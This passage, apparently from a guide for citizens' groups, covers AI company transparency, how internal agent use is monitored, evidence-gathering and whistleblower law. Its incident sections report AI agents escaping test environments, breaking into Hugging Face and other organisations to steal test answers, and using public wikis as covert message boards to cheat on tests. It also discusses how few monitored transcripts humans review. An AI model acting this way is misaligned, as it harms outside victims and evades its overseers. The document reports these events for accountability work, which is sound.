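Scores also depend on who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team had to compile, partly because they could reveal things no outsider would have found. Anthropic and Mistral wrote theirs in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the proportion of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 likewise came from a change in who supplied the information.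 *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but also accepted unpublished information from companies.

The best evidence of a decline is that companies have stopped answering specific questions they used to answer. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company answered the same question in 2025. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model that listed the harmful behaviour it tried to prevent, but Wan and colleagues found nothing comparable for Llama 4.

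There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. The paper that Wan and colleagues published in a journal in 2026 is the 2025 edition, and it covers models that newer ones have replaced, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. A group can reuse the questions but should not quote the scores as current. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 company reports, which are useful examples for writing a new one.

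An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, can do some of the searching. The index team tried one on six companies. For each company, on average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. It was best at finding facts scattered across many web pages and worse at reading long technical documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so someone who understood the question still had to check each answer.

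The public can know less about products built on AI models than about the models themselves. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge and colleagues examined 30 AI agents available by December 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23 (*Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). A school that buys such an agent may find a long transparency report on the underlying model but nothing on how the agent itself behaves.

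### Why release reports miss internal deployment

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for research from February and sells a smaller version in August. The August transparency report will normally describe the version on sale. Readers may learn little about what the larger model did in the company's systems for those six months, or about who could have stopped it. If the company never sells the larger model, it may publish no transparency report on it. The index has the same limit, because its team scores released flagship models.

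Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that two incidents OpenAI reported in July 2026 involved internal models that the public never had access to. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, a model that OpenAI had told to keep its test results private got onto the internet and posted them.

An AI model can harm people outside the company before it is released. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit that develops AI safety standards, compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Internal models also help build and monitor their successors, so a fault in one may affect a later model that the public does use. A company could reply that nobody expects a carmaker to publish a report on each prototype it tests, but that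 comparison holds only if testing harms nobody outside the company.

One remedy is for companies to report on a fixed schedule and cover their systems as a whole. Anthropic did this in a February 2026 risk report. The company included a section on how it monitors internal use in the report, which runs to more than 100 pages, but withheld one appendix entirely.

### What companies disclose about AI agents doing their research

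*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of internal use so far. It was published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, and collects what the companies had disclosed about AI agents that do AI research. The paper uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of that research from people to agents, and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what work to do and what to approve.

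The largest change has been in the work itself. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in November. Anthropic also grades tasks from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. By August, 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4, where an agent does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, up from under 1% in February. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

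People still make the important decisions at both companies, such as whether to release a model, but they review very little of what the agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic checks each action before it happens, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of those to people.

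Anthropic did not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from a second figure, the rate at which the system flags them, which is one or two per thousand:

- at one per thousand, 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week
- at two per thousand, 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

If people read 50 of them, they read between one in a million and one in two million.

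The calculation covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and only this safety review. It doesn't count the results engineers look at when they work with agents. The 50 are not a random sample, because the system tries to pick out the most serious cases. Reviewing such a tiny share is enough only if the monitors reliably find the dangerous transcripts, and the public can't tell from the published figures whether they do.

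Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose testing the whole system with deliberate mistakes. Suppose testers plant 200 flaws in the agents' work, such as code changes that contain a hidden way in. If the monitors and human reviewers together find 182, they have missed 18, or 9%. American airports already test their staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Apollo has run tests of this kind on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published one on its human reviewers. Such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

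A second proposed measure is the time it takes to stop a problem. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, a person began to review it 3 minutes later, and the company shut down the agent's run two and a half hours after that. The total was up to 168 minutes, most of it after the review began. If a sudden surge produced 5,000 flagged transcripts, reviewers reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks to get through them, although a company would presumably bring in more people in an emergency.

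For decisions, the proposal is that companies publish or report:

- the level of automation for each type of task, with a note of any line of research in which agents lead every task
- how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking
- which decisions only people may make, and any case in which an agent made one anyway
- how often people reject bad proposals that testers have planted among the agents' recommendations

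Breaking automation down by type of task matters because an average can hide how the work is distributed. If agents lead 26% of the work, they might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people involved throughout, or every task in about a quarter of the projects, with hardly any human direction. The test with planted proposals addresses the separate worry that people approve whatever they are shown. In 86% of cases in an Anthropic trial, people chose the option their agent had secretly been told to favour.

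Apollo has an interest in the outcome, because it wants independent bodies to examine these reports and OpenAI has hired it for such work. Its forecast that agents may be doing all of this research by 2027 or 2028 also relies on the companies' own expectations. But its figures are ones the companies chose to publish. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI down, and it offers its own numbers as a start. The companies deserve credit for this, but they choose their own measures, and OpenAI's ratio of workdays can't be compared with Anthropic's levels of automation.

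Some of the figures are also hard to check. Anthropic said that in one week of July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. METR later carried out what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date, but a planned check of the computing power used for safety was dropped midway, and the public version of the assessment left out most of the decisive evidence. The 6% figure therefore counts as public, but the records behind it are still known only to the company.

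### Finding the reason for a secret

A company has little reason to volunteer more than "this is confidential". In 2025, Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. A group can often work out more by asking what someone could do with the withheld information and who has already published something similar.

Security is a good reason to withhold a fact that would help someone steal a model or get past a monitor, such as the exact pattern that sets off an alarm. The average time before a person responds to an alarm is less useful to an attacker, and a company could publish last year's figure. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other things. A group can ask for the same level of detail on other subjects.

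Publishing some information could also help someone hurt people. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain instructions for making one. The developer can keep the questions secret and still publish when it ran the test, who marked it and whether the model crossed the danger threshold.

Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to judge. Google argues that the computing power used to train a model, combined with the model's size and design and a summary of its data, could reveal its methods to competitors and attackers. This is a serious argument, because facts that are harmless alone can be revealing together, but it doesn't rule out publishing one item, or all of them after a year. The case for secrecy is weaker when rivals already have the information. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider to the index team even though its main suppliers are widely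 known. A contract may have barred OpenAI from naming the provider, but the team generally gives a point to a company that clearly explains such a restriction.

Fear of lawsuits explains much of why AI companies disclose so little about their training data. Anthropic paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle one copyright case, and a developer that lists the books it used gives the writers evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that liability also discourages companies from publishing risks. A group can look for lawsuits related to the missing information and check whether the company disclosed more before they began. The company's fear may be reasonable, but the people suing may need that information to find out whether the company harmed them. A disclosure requirement for every developer would at least keep the most candid one from being the only one to face this risk.

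No company says it is withholding a figure out of embarrassment, so outsiders can only infer it. The inference is strongest when other explanations fail and the company published the same figure when it was flattering. It is also easy to get wrong. One company told the index team that its staff were too busy to prepare a report, and sometimes a company may never have measured the figure. Anthropic, for example, has said that it did not extensively evaluate the human stage of its transcript review, so it may not have a miss rate to publish. It helps to ask whether a company has a figure before asking why it is secret.

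Assessors can help decide whether a company's reason for withholding information is genuine. Anthropic says in its *2025 pilot risk report* that it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify publishing it. It showed METR the full text and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. A citizens' group can't see the missing passages, but it can ask for METR's answer.

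The weekly number of transcripts at Anthropic, for example, would hardly help a thief or a terrorist. A rival might learn something about how heavily Anthropic uses agents, but the company has already published the two figures needed to calculate it. A request for the exact number should therefore meet little resistance, so it makes sense to ask early.

### Starting from who will use the answer

Some facts may not be worth campaigning for, even if there is no good reason to keep them secret. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that companies should first ask who will read a report and what decision it will help those readers make. Investors want to know about financial risk, while human rights groups want to know how a product affects people. A table of test scores may be useful to a researcher but mean almost nothing to a legislator. Allison-Hope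 and Wallace also want companies to report regularly and in the same format, so that readers can compare years and companies. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations of this kind and is a client of Allison-Hope's.

Their approach would spare citizens many pages that nobody reads, but nobody can predict every use of a fact. Apollo used Anthropic's published flagging rate to calculate how few transcripts people read, though Anthropic hadn't published it for that purpose. If companies decide who the audience is, they can also leave out the readers most likely to object. The group would be safer applying the test to its own requests and opposing it as a limit on what companies publish.

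Next to each question on its list, the group writes who would use the answer and for what decision. Parents deciding whether a school should use a chatbot need the results of tests with teenagers, but not the size of the training data. A legislator deciding whether to require a person to approve every large training run needs to know how often reviewers miss planted flaws.

The notes also show who needs the answer. Apollo would accept confidential reports to government for much of what it proposes, which may be enough when an official can act alone. But confidential reports are not enough when the decision depends on voters or employees, who may need the facts to be common knowledge before they act.

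## Gathering evidence the companies do not supply

Much of what an AI company does leaves evidence in places it doesn't control, even when it refuses to answer questions. It needs permits to build a data centre, and it has to let customers use the models it sells. A citizens' group with a few volunteers can collect some of this evidence itself and take harder questions to reporters, who have more time, better lawyers and practice at getting people to talk.

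### What outsiders can find out for themselves

Released models are the easiest thing to examine. Suppose a parents' group wants to know how often a chatbot gives 13-year-olds dangerous advice about dieting. Volunteers send it 200 messages like those a child might write, note the date and model version, and have two people judge each answer separately. If 12 answers are dangerous, the rate is 6%, and the true rate for messages like these is probably between 3.5% and 10%. Even if none of the 200 answers is dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 in a million such conversations.

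The group should test the product that children use, because the version sold to programmers may have different safeguards. It should also keep full transcripts, since the company can change the model overnight. These tests do not cover models the company uses only internally. A company could also treat suspected testers differently from other users. Anthropic's withdrawn policy of silently giving some users worse answers shows that this is technically possible.

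Local and state agencies hold records on data centres. A building permit gives the size of the site and its owner, often a shell company that the group has to trace through a business register. An air-quality permit lists generators and gas turbines, and a power contract filed with a state regulator may give the number of megawatts. These records show what a company is allowed to build and how much power it is allowed to draw, so they are worth checking against the site itself. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis. The company had applied for a permit for 15.

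Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their main risks and legal disputes, and regulators can punish them for misleading investors. Court files can be more revealing, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and its executives to answer questions under oath. The complaint that opens a case contains only one side's allegations, so the exhibits and sworn testimony are usually better evidence. US federal courts charge 10 cents a page for most documents, up to $3 each, and the CourtListener archive has free copies of many.

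A public records request goes to a government body, so it can't obtain papers that only a company holds. US federal agencies are supposed to answer within 20 working days, though many take far longer. They can withhold trade secrets and don't have to create new records. A request for "the city utility's electricity contract with this company, and emails about it from January to March" will therefore work better than one for everything about the data centre.

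The AI Incident Database and a similar collection run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development gather reports of harm involving AI. They are useful for finding earlier cases and people who might talk, but they are a poor measure of trends because most entries come from news reports. If reporters cover AI accidents twice as often, the count may double even if the number of accidents stays the same.

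### Estimating the computing power behind a model

A few of these facts are enough to estimate how much computing went into a model:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training actually achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

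100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

That is three times California's threshold for a frontier model, which this run would have crossed on its 29th day. The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any of them halves the result.

| Changed assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 chips instead of 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^15 operations a second instead of 10^15 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
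| 30% utilisation instead of 40% | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 30 days instead of 90 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The number of chips can often be estimated from the site's power supply. If a contract provides 150 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site can run 100,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, it can run only 75,000. The chip's speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet, but it is easy to pick the wrong figure. Nvidia's sheet for its H100 chip lists nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second, which applies only when the chip can skip certain zeros in the calculation. The speed for ordinary training is about half that. The length of the training run is usually the hardest to establish, since outsiders may know only when the chips arrived and when the model came out.

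If each of the four inputs could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.3, and all four errors went the same way, the answer would be wrong by a factor of nearly 3. Independent errors usually cancel in part, so the combined error is likely to be a factor of about 1.7. That gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 × 10^26, and the group could say with some confidence that the run crossed California's threshold, but not by how much. If all four inputs came from one company announcement, the errors might not be independent, and it would be safer to use the wider range based on a factor of 3.

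A second method works for models whose size is public. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which makes 3.8 × 10^25 operations. It also reported 30.8 million chip-hours, which the first method converts to 4.4 × 10^25 operations if utilisation was 40%. The two estimates agree to within about a sixth, which is good evidence that the arithmetic works. But they can't show whether a data centre spent those 90 days training one model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers.

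### How the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in

The first public account of what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026 came from Hugging Face itself, and no permit or power contract would have revealed it. On 16 July, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of its systems, and that the company did not know which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They had been taking a test of hacking ability and had gone looking for the answers.

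Reporters filled in dates that OpenAI's announcement had left out. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* in The Straits Times. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The sources said OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had gone public and called the FBI. They said the two companies first spoke about the intrusion around 20 July. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't answer when Reuters asked what they were.

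OpenAI's announcement had said that its security team discovered the activity internally. That may be true in a narrow sense, since the company's full report of 26 August, as Metz and Stone describe it in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, traced the first alert to the agents' actions inside OpenAI's own network. But someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought that OpenAI caught the break-in as it happened. The August report also revealed that the models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an OpenAI team had noticed. The company accepted that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier.

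OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found on 24 July that its models had broken into three organisations, and disclosed this on 30 July. Two of the three had not known about the break-ins, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The earliest case in Anthropic's review dated from April, but in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found unauthorised access from before then.

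Meta didn't find its case by itself either. According to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Meta's testing contractor, Irregular, told the company that one of Meta's models had broken into an outside service. The news site The Information reported this on 5 August, and Meta confirmed it the same day. Irregular had also run the test environments in Anthropic's three cases and in another OpenAI case that came out that week. Two companies had therefore made the same mistake with the same contractor, although their cases had looked like separate confirmations of a wider problem.

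The delays varied widely, and the shortest was the one in which the victim noticed and published.

| Event | When it happened | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | 5 days, then 10 |
| OpenAI's test models reach the open internet | by 26 May | OpenAI, 26 August | 3 months |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | from April | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
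| OpenAI's agents flood the software library RubyGems | from 11 May | Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit, in September | 4 months |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | 97 days |

RubyGems noticed the flood of packages in May and suspended new sign-ups, but the public did not know which company was responsible until September. Nightingale Collective found that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and that the agents had opened 49 of the same files as a swarm of OpenAI agents on a German wiki. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that OpenAI then confirmed it was responsible.

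An outside research group discovered that OpenAI's agents had used the German wiki as a message board for cheating on tests, and other investigators then looked for the same traces elsewhere. Reuters collected findings from six of them for The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites, Sydney Von Arx's group counted 23, and everyone Reuters spoke to put the number above ten. They searched for identical strings of text, matching usernames and the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced the activity to internet addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service. These addresses are weak evidence on their own because many other customers rent the same machines, but an identical string left on two unrelated sites in the same week is hard to explain by chance.

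Another nonprofit, Transluce, searched thousands of requests that users had sent to a public web security service. It found signs of AI agent activity as early as 6 March, and attempts in May to get past the defences of the University of New Mexico's digital library and a US statistics site. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* adds that Transluce saw no sign that either attempt worked.

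By 25 September, the companies, researchers and officials had disclosed more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a person briefed on OpenAI's own review put its count at about two dozen in mid-September, and the number was rising. In the same article, people familiar with the review attributed its slowness to a compartmentalised process shaped by lawyers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged deeper investigation, and said it was dealing with the most serious cases first and the whole review would take months.

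Companies have good reasons to hold back some details at first, since early accounts are often wrong and a description of a security hole can help other attackers until someone fixes it. Neither reason explains a long wait before telling the victim. OpenAI found the Australian case in August and reported it on 10 September in an email to a general government inbox, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called unacceptable. On 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure how much a case mattered.

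Press questions seem to have sped up some of the notices. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, received an unsigned email from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters gave its findings to the company. The University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service the agents had apparently used, also heard from OpenAI shortly after the story appeared. But outsiders could find only what the agents had left on public websites. They could not see the models moving around OpenAI's own network in May, which the public knows about because OpenAI chose to publish it.

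### How reporters check a technical claim

The Reuters investigation into the wikis is a good model for a citizens' group that has a technical finding but few specialists. The reporters examined the underlying data as well as the researchers' summaries, and they asked OpenAI and the website owners to respond. They also compared the findings of several groups that had used different methods, which made the shared finding of more than ten sites stronger than any single count. They told readers that they could not verify every claim.

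A group should also check how many original sources a story has. In November, *USA povolily téměř 880 tisíc čipů pro Čínu* (iDNES.cz, in Czech) and *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа за китайски компании* (24 Chasa, in Bulgarian) both reported that the US had approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China. One relied on The New York Times and the other on Reuters, which had both used the same records from a congressional committee, so the reports from all four outlets count as one piece of evidence.

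Many of the errors in AI coverage come from test scores. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a rival with 83% may be no better. The number of tries a model gets also matters. If it solves a task in 30% of attempts and the company counts the task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the published figure will be about 97%. Both figures are accurate, but a customer who runs the model once has only a 30% chance of success. In the Hugging Face case, the models were trying to steal the answers to the test, so a high score obtained that way would have measured how well they could get the answers.

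Reporters can also repeat a company's description without noticing how it serves the company. OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented" and attributed it to state-of-the-art abilities, which admitted a failure but also promoted its product. Combs (2026) questioned this description in an article titled *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* Pure marketing is an unlikely explanation, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to make the model behave well. However, it also reported that one model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, which is evidence against that description.

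The word "rogue" can make very different events sound alike. Reuters noted that the messages on the wikis fell short of hacking and were closer to spam, yet a tally of "rogue AI incidents" would include them alongside the Hugging Face intrusion. The agent that broke into a government health portal did reach files that were not public, but Australian officials said the portal held only statistics and no individual's medical information. Describing this only as a break-in at a health portal makes it sound like a theft of patients' records.

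Almost everyone who understands these systems well enough to comment has some stake in the subject. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that AI safety had to be solved in the open, and his company hosts open models. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation, Palisade Research, studies dangerous behaviour in AI agents, told Reuters that government oversight was necessary. Either may be right. A reporter can use such people as sources for facts that someone else can check, and tell readers about their stake when quoting their opinions.

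### Who pays for the reporting

Wire services such as Reuters and Bloomberg belong to companies that earn much of their money from financial, legal and business customers. Those customers want early, accurate news about large companies and are less likely to need a long investigation of a school's tutoring software. Specialist sites such as The Information rely mainly on expensive subscriptions, which give them a reason to break stories but keep many people from reading those stories. Philanthropy pays for some other reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, uses donations to place reporters in newsrooms, and some of its donors are worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Readers have as much reason to know about that funding as about an AI company's advertising in a newspaper.

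Many publishers also sell their work to AI companies. The Associated Press, TIME and News Corp have licensed articles to OpenAI. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and has licensed its work to Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic.

A newspaper with such ties can still publish stories that damage the company. Reuters agreed in 2024 to supply news to Meta's chatbot, and in August 2025 it published internal Meta rules that had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. Any influence is more likely to keep editors from assigning some stories, and outsiders can't count those. Readers can at least check whether an outlet discloses its deals and lawsuits in articles about the companies involved, as several routinely do.

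Reporters' dependence on access may matter more from day to day. A company chooses which reporters see a model before release and which interview its chief executive. A reporter who has a new model for one afternoon before publication can describe the demonstration but hardly has time to run the 200-message test. Reporters who rely on court files, permits and former employees need less from the company, but their work takes longer and sometimes produces nothing.

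Legal threats are hardest on small organisations. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics for information about their funding and communications. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Even if that was a fair question in the lawsuit, a nonprofit with three employees still has to hire a lawyer to answer it. Some US states have laws that let a judge quickly dismiss a suit meant to silence criticism. Before publishing anything that accuses a company of wrongdoing, a citizens' group should check whether its state has such a law and have a lawyer read the text.

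### The reporting on chip exports to China

In October and November 2026, The New York Times published a series of reports on how Nvidia's AI chips were reaching China despite US controls. The newspaper had also investigated the subject in 2024, in a report that appears in Deccan Herald as *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. Its reporters interviewed more than 85 officials, executives and analysts and visited companies in three Chinese cities. One seller showed them messages about a shipment worth $103 million.

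The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) describes how reporters used simple checks to gather much of the new evidence on New Matrix, a Chinese company that the US Commerce Department had cleared to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into computers. They went to its listed address in Beijing and found an empty office with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the property managers had no record of the company. Corporate records tied its owners to an investment fund on a US trade blacklist. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front, though the empty office doesn't prove it.

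The newspaper also compared Nvidia's statements with its actions. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, on a list of firms it would not deal with. Shipping records showed that more than 800 million dollars' worth of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over the next eight months, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The reporters used job listings, LinkedIn profiles and other sources to work out that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees checked compliance with export law. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, while US authorities were charging some of Nvidia's customers with doing so.

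Other newsrooms followed. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that Nvidia counted sales to a data centre company in San Jose as American, although the buyer's parent was Chinese-owned. CBS had asked C4ADS, a nonprofit that specialises in public records, to examine the ownership data.

The government acted in the same month. On 16 November the Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's computing power in third countries. Three days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee published export licence records, which the law normally keeps confidential. They showed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the department had approved 879,868. Four companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%.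 Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said New Matrix and another company whose empty office the reporters had visited were fake. The committee arranged closed-door interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel for early December, and Mast planned to question the commerce secretary.

The two companies Mast named are the clearest link between the reporting and the official response. But Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and that scandal also drew attention in Washington to suspected illegal exports. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the reporters' work on company records and addresses. The rule on rented computing may have been in preparation for months, and Mast had also opposed the exports on principle. The reporting probably affected the timing and gave the committee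 particular companies to ask about, but nobody can tell whether the restrictions would have come without it.

The companies and the department dispute that anything improper happened. Nvidia says its shipments were legal and approved, that the licences came with strict conditions, and that it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The Commerce Department says it consulted several other agencies before granting licences. iDNES.cz points out that a company's presence on the Pentagon's list doesn't mean its chips will serve the military. China's government also held back purchases, partly to favour domestic manufacturers. The published licences show what the US allowed, but it is still unknown how many of the 879,868 chips arrived.

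## Employees who disclose information or protest together

Employees of an AI company can find out what a model did inside the company's own network, which nobody can learn from shipping records or an empty office. They are also expensive to replace, so the company has reason to listen when many of them object at once.

In an open letter in June 2024, AI researchers wrote that AI companies knew a great deal that the public didn't about their systems' abilities and safeguards, and that the companies had only weak duties to tell governments any of it and none to tell anyone else. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes their conclusion that staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks outside criticism of AI companies works partly because the companies fear that their staff will decide they work for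 "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep people and hire new ones.

### What the law protects, from the internal channel to the press

Suppose an engineer discovers that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it, and her managers plan to use it for research anyway. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, so it won't help her if no law forbids the plan. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that new risks from AI often involve no violation of the law. Protecting only reports of violations therefore leaves out many of the warnings that would be most useful while there are still few rules. The argument for this restriction is that a court can compare conduct with a written rule, but to judge a danger it has to choose between experts' predictions.

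SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It protects "covered employees", whose job includes dealing with the risk of the most serious incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under the statute's definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. The model must also escape control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. A chatbot whose advice contributed to 300 separate suicides would probably fall outside the definition, because the deaths would not come from one incident. New York already protects workers who report a serious danger, even if it threatens only one person.

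The engineer would normally start inside the company. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. If only six people know about the monitor, though, the company can probably guess who sent the report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying. She may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it, which is a stricter test. It would help her to write down what she saw, and when, before she reports it.

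The company must pass these reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except to anyone the report accuses. A warning from early January might therefore not reach the board until the end of March. An employee could write to the directors herself, which would be quicker but riskier, because SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over" the employee without specifying whether that includes a director. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo about the danger of espionage while he was a safety researcher there. By his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. A spokesperson denied that his warnings were the reason, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024, in Hungarian).

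Outside the company, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about safeguards. That may be easier for the engineer, who may be unable to show that 50 people could die but could show that the company's published framework promised a monitor the model can't switch off. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and that SB 53 doesn't require officials to keep her name confidential. A member of Congress may not count as a federal authority.

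She loses this protection if she takes the same facts to an outside assessor or a newspaper, even if she thinks people are in imminent danger. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, who works on policy at the same institute, knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. No trade secret would be safe if every employee could legally give it to an organisation of her choice. A company can still permit such disclosures, as Anthropic has done for most of what its staff might tell METR. A reporter or citizens' group that hears from an employee would do better to ask for a lead it can check elsewhere than for a document. Even a hint may breach her contract, so she should talk to a lawyer first.

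If a company dismisses an employee after she makes a protected report, she must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Under the text on FindLaw, a judge can issue an emergency order, which stays in force during an appeal, and must consider whether the company's action has frightened the employee's colleagues.

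These rules matter because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

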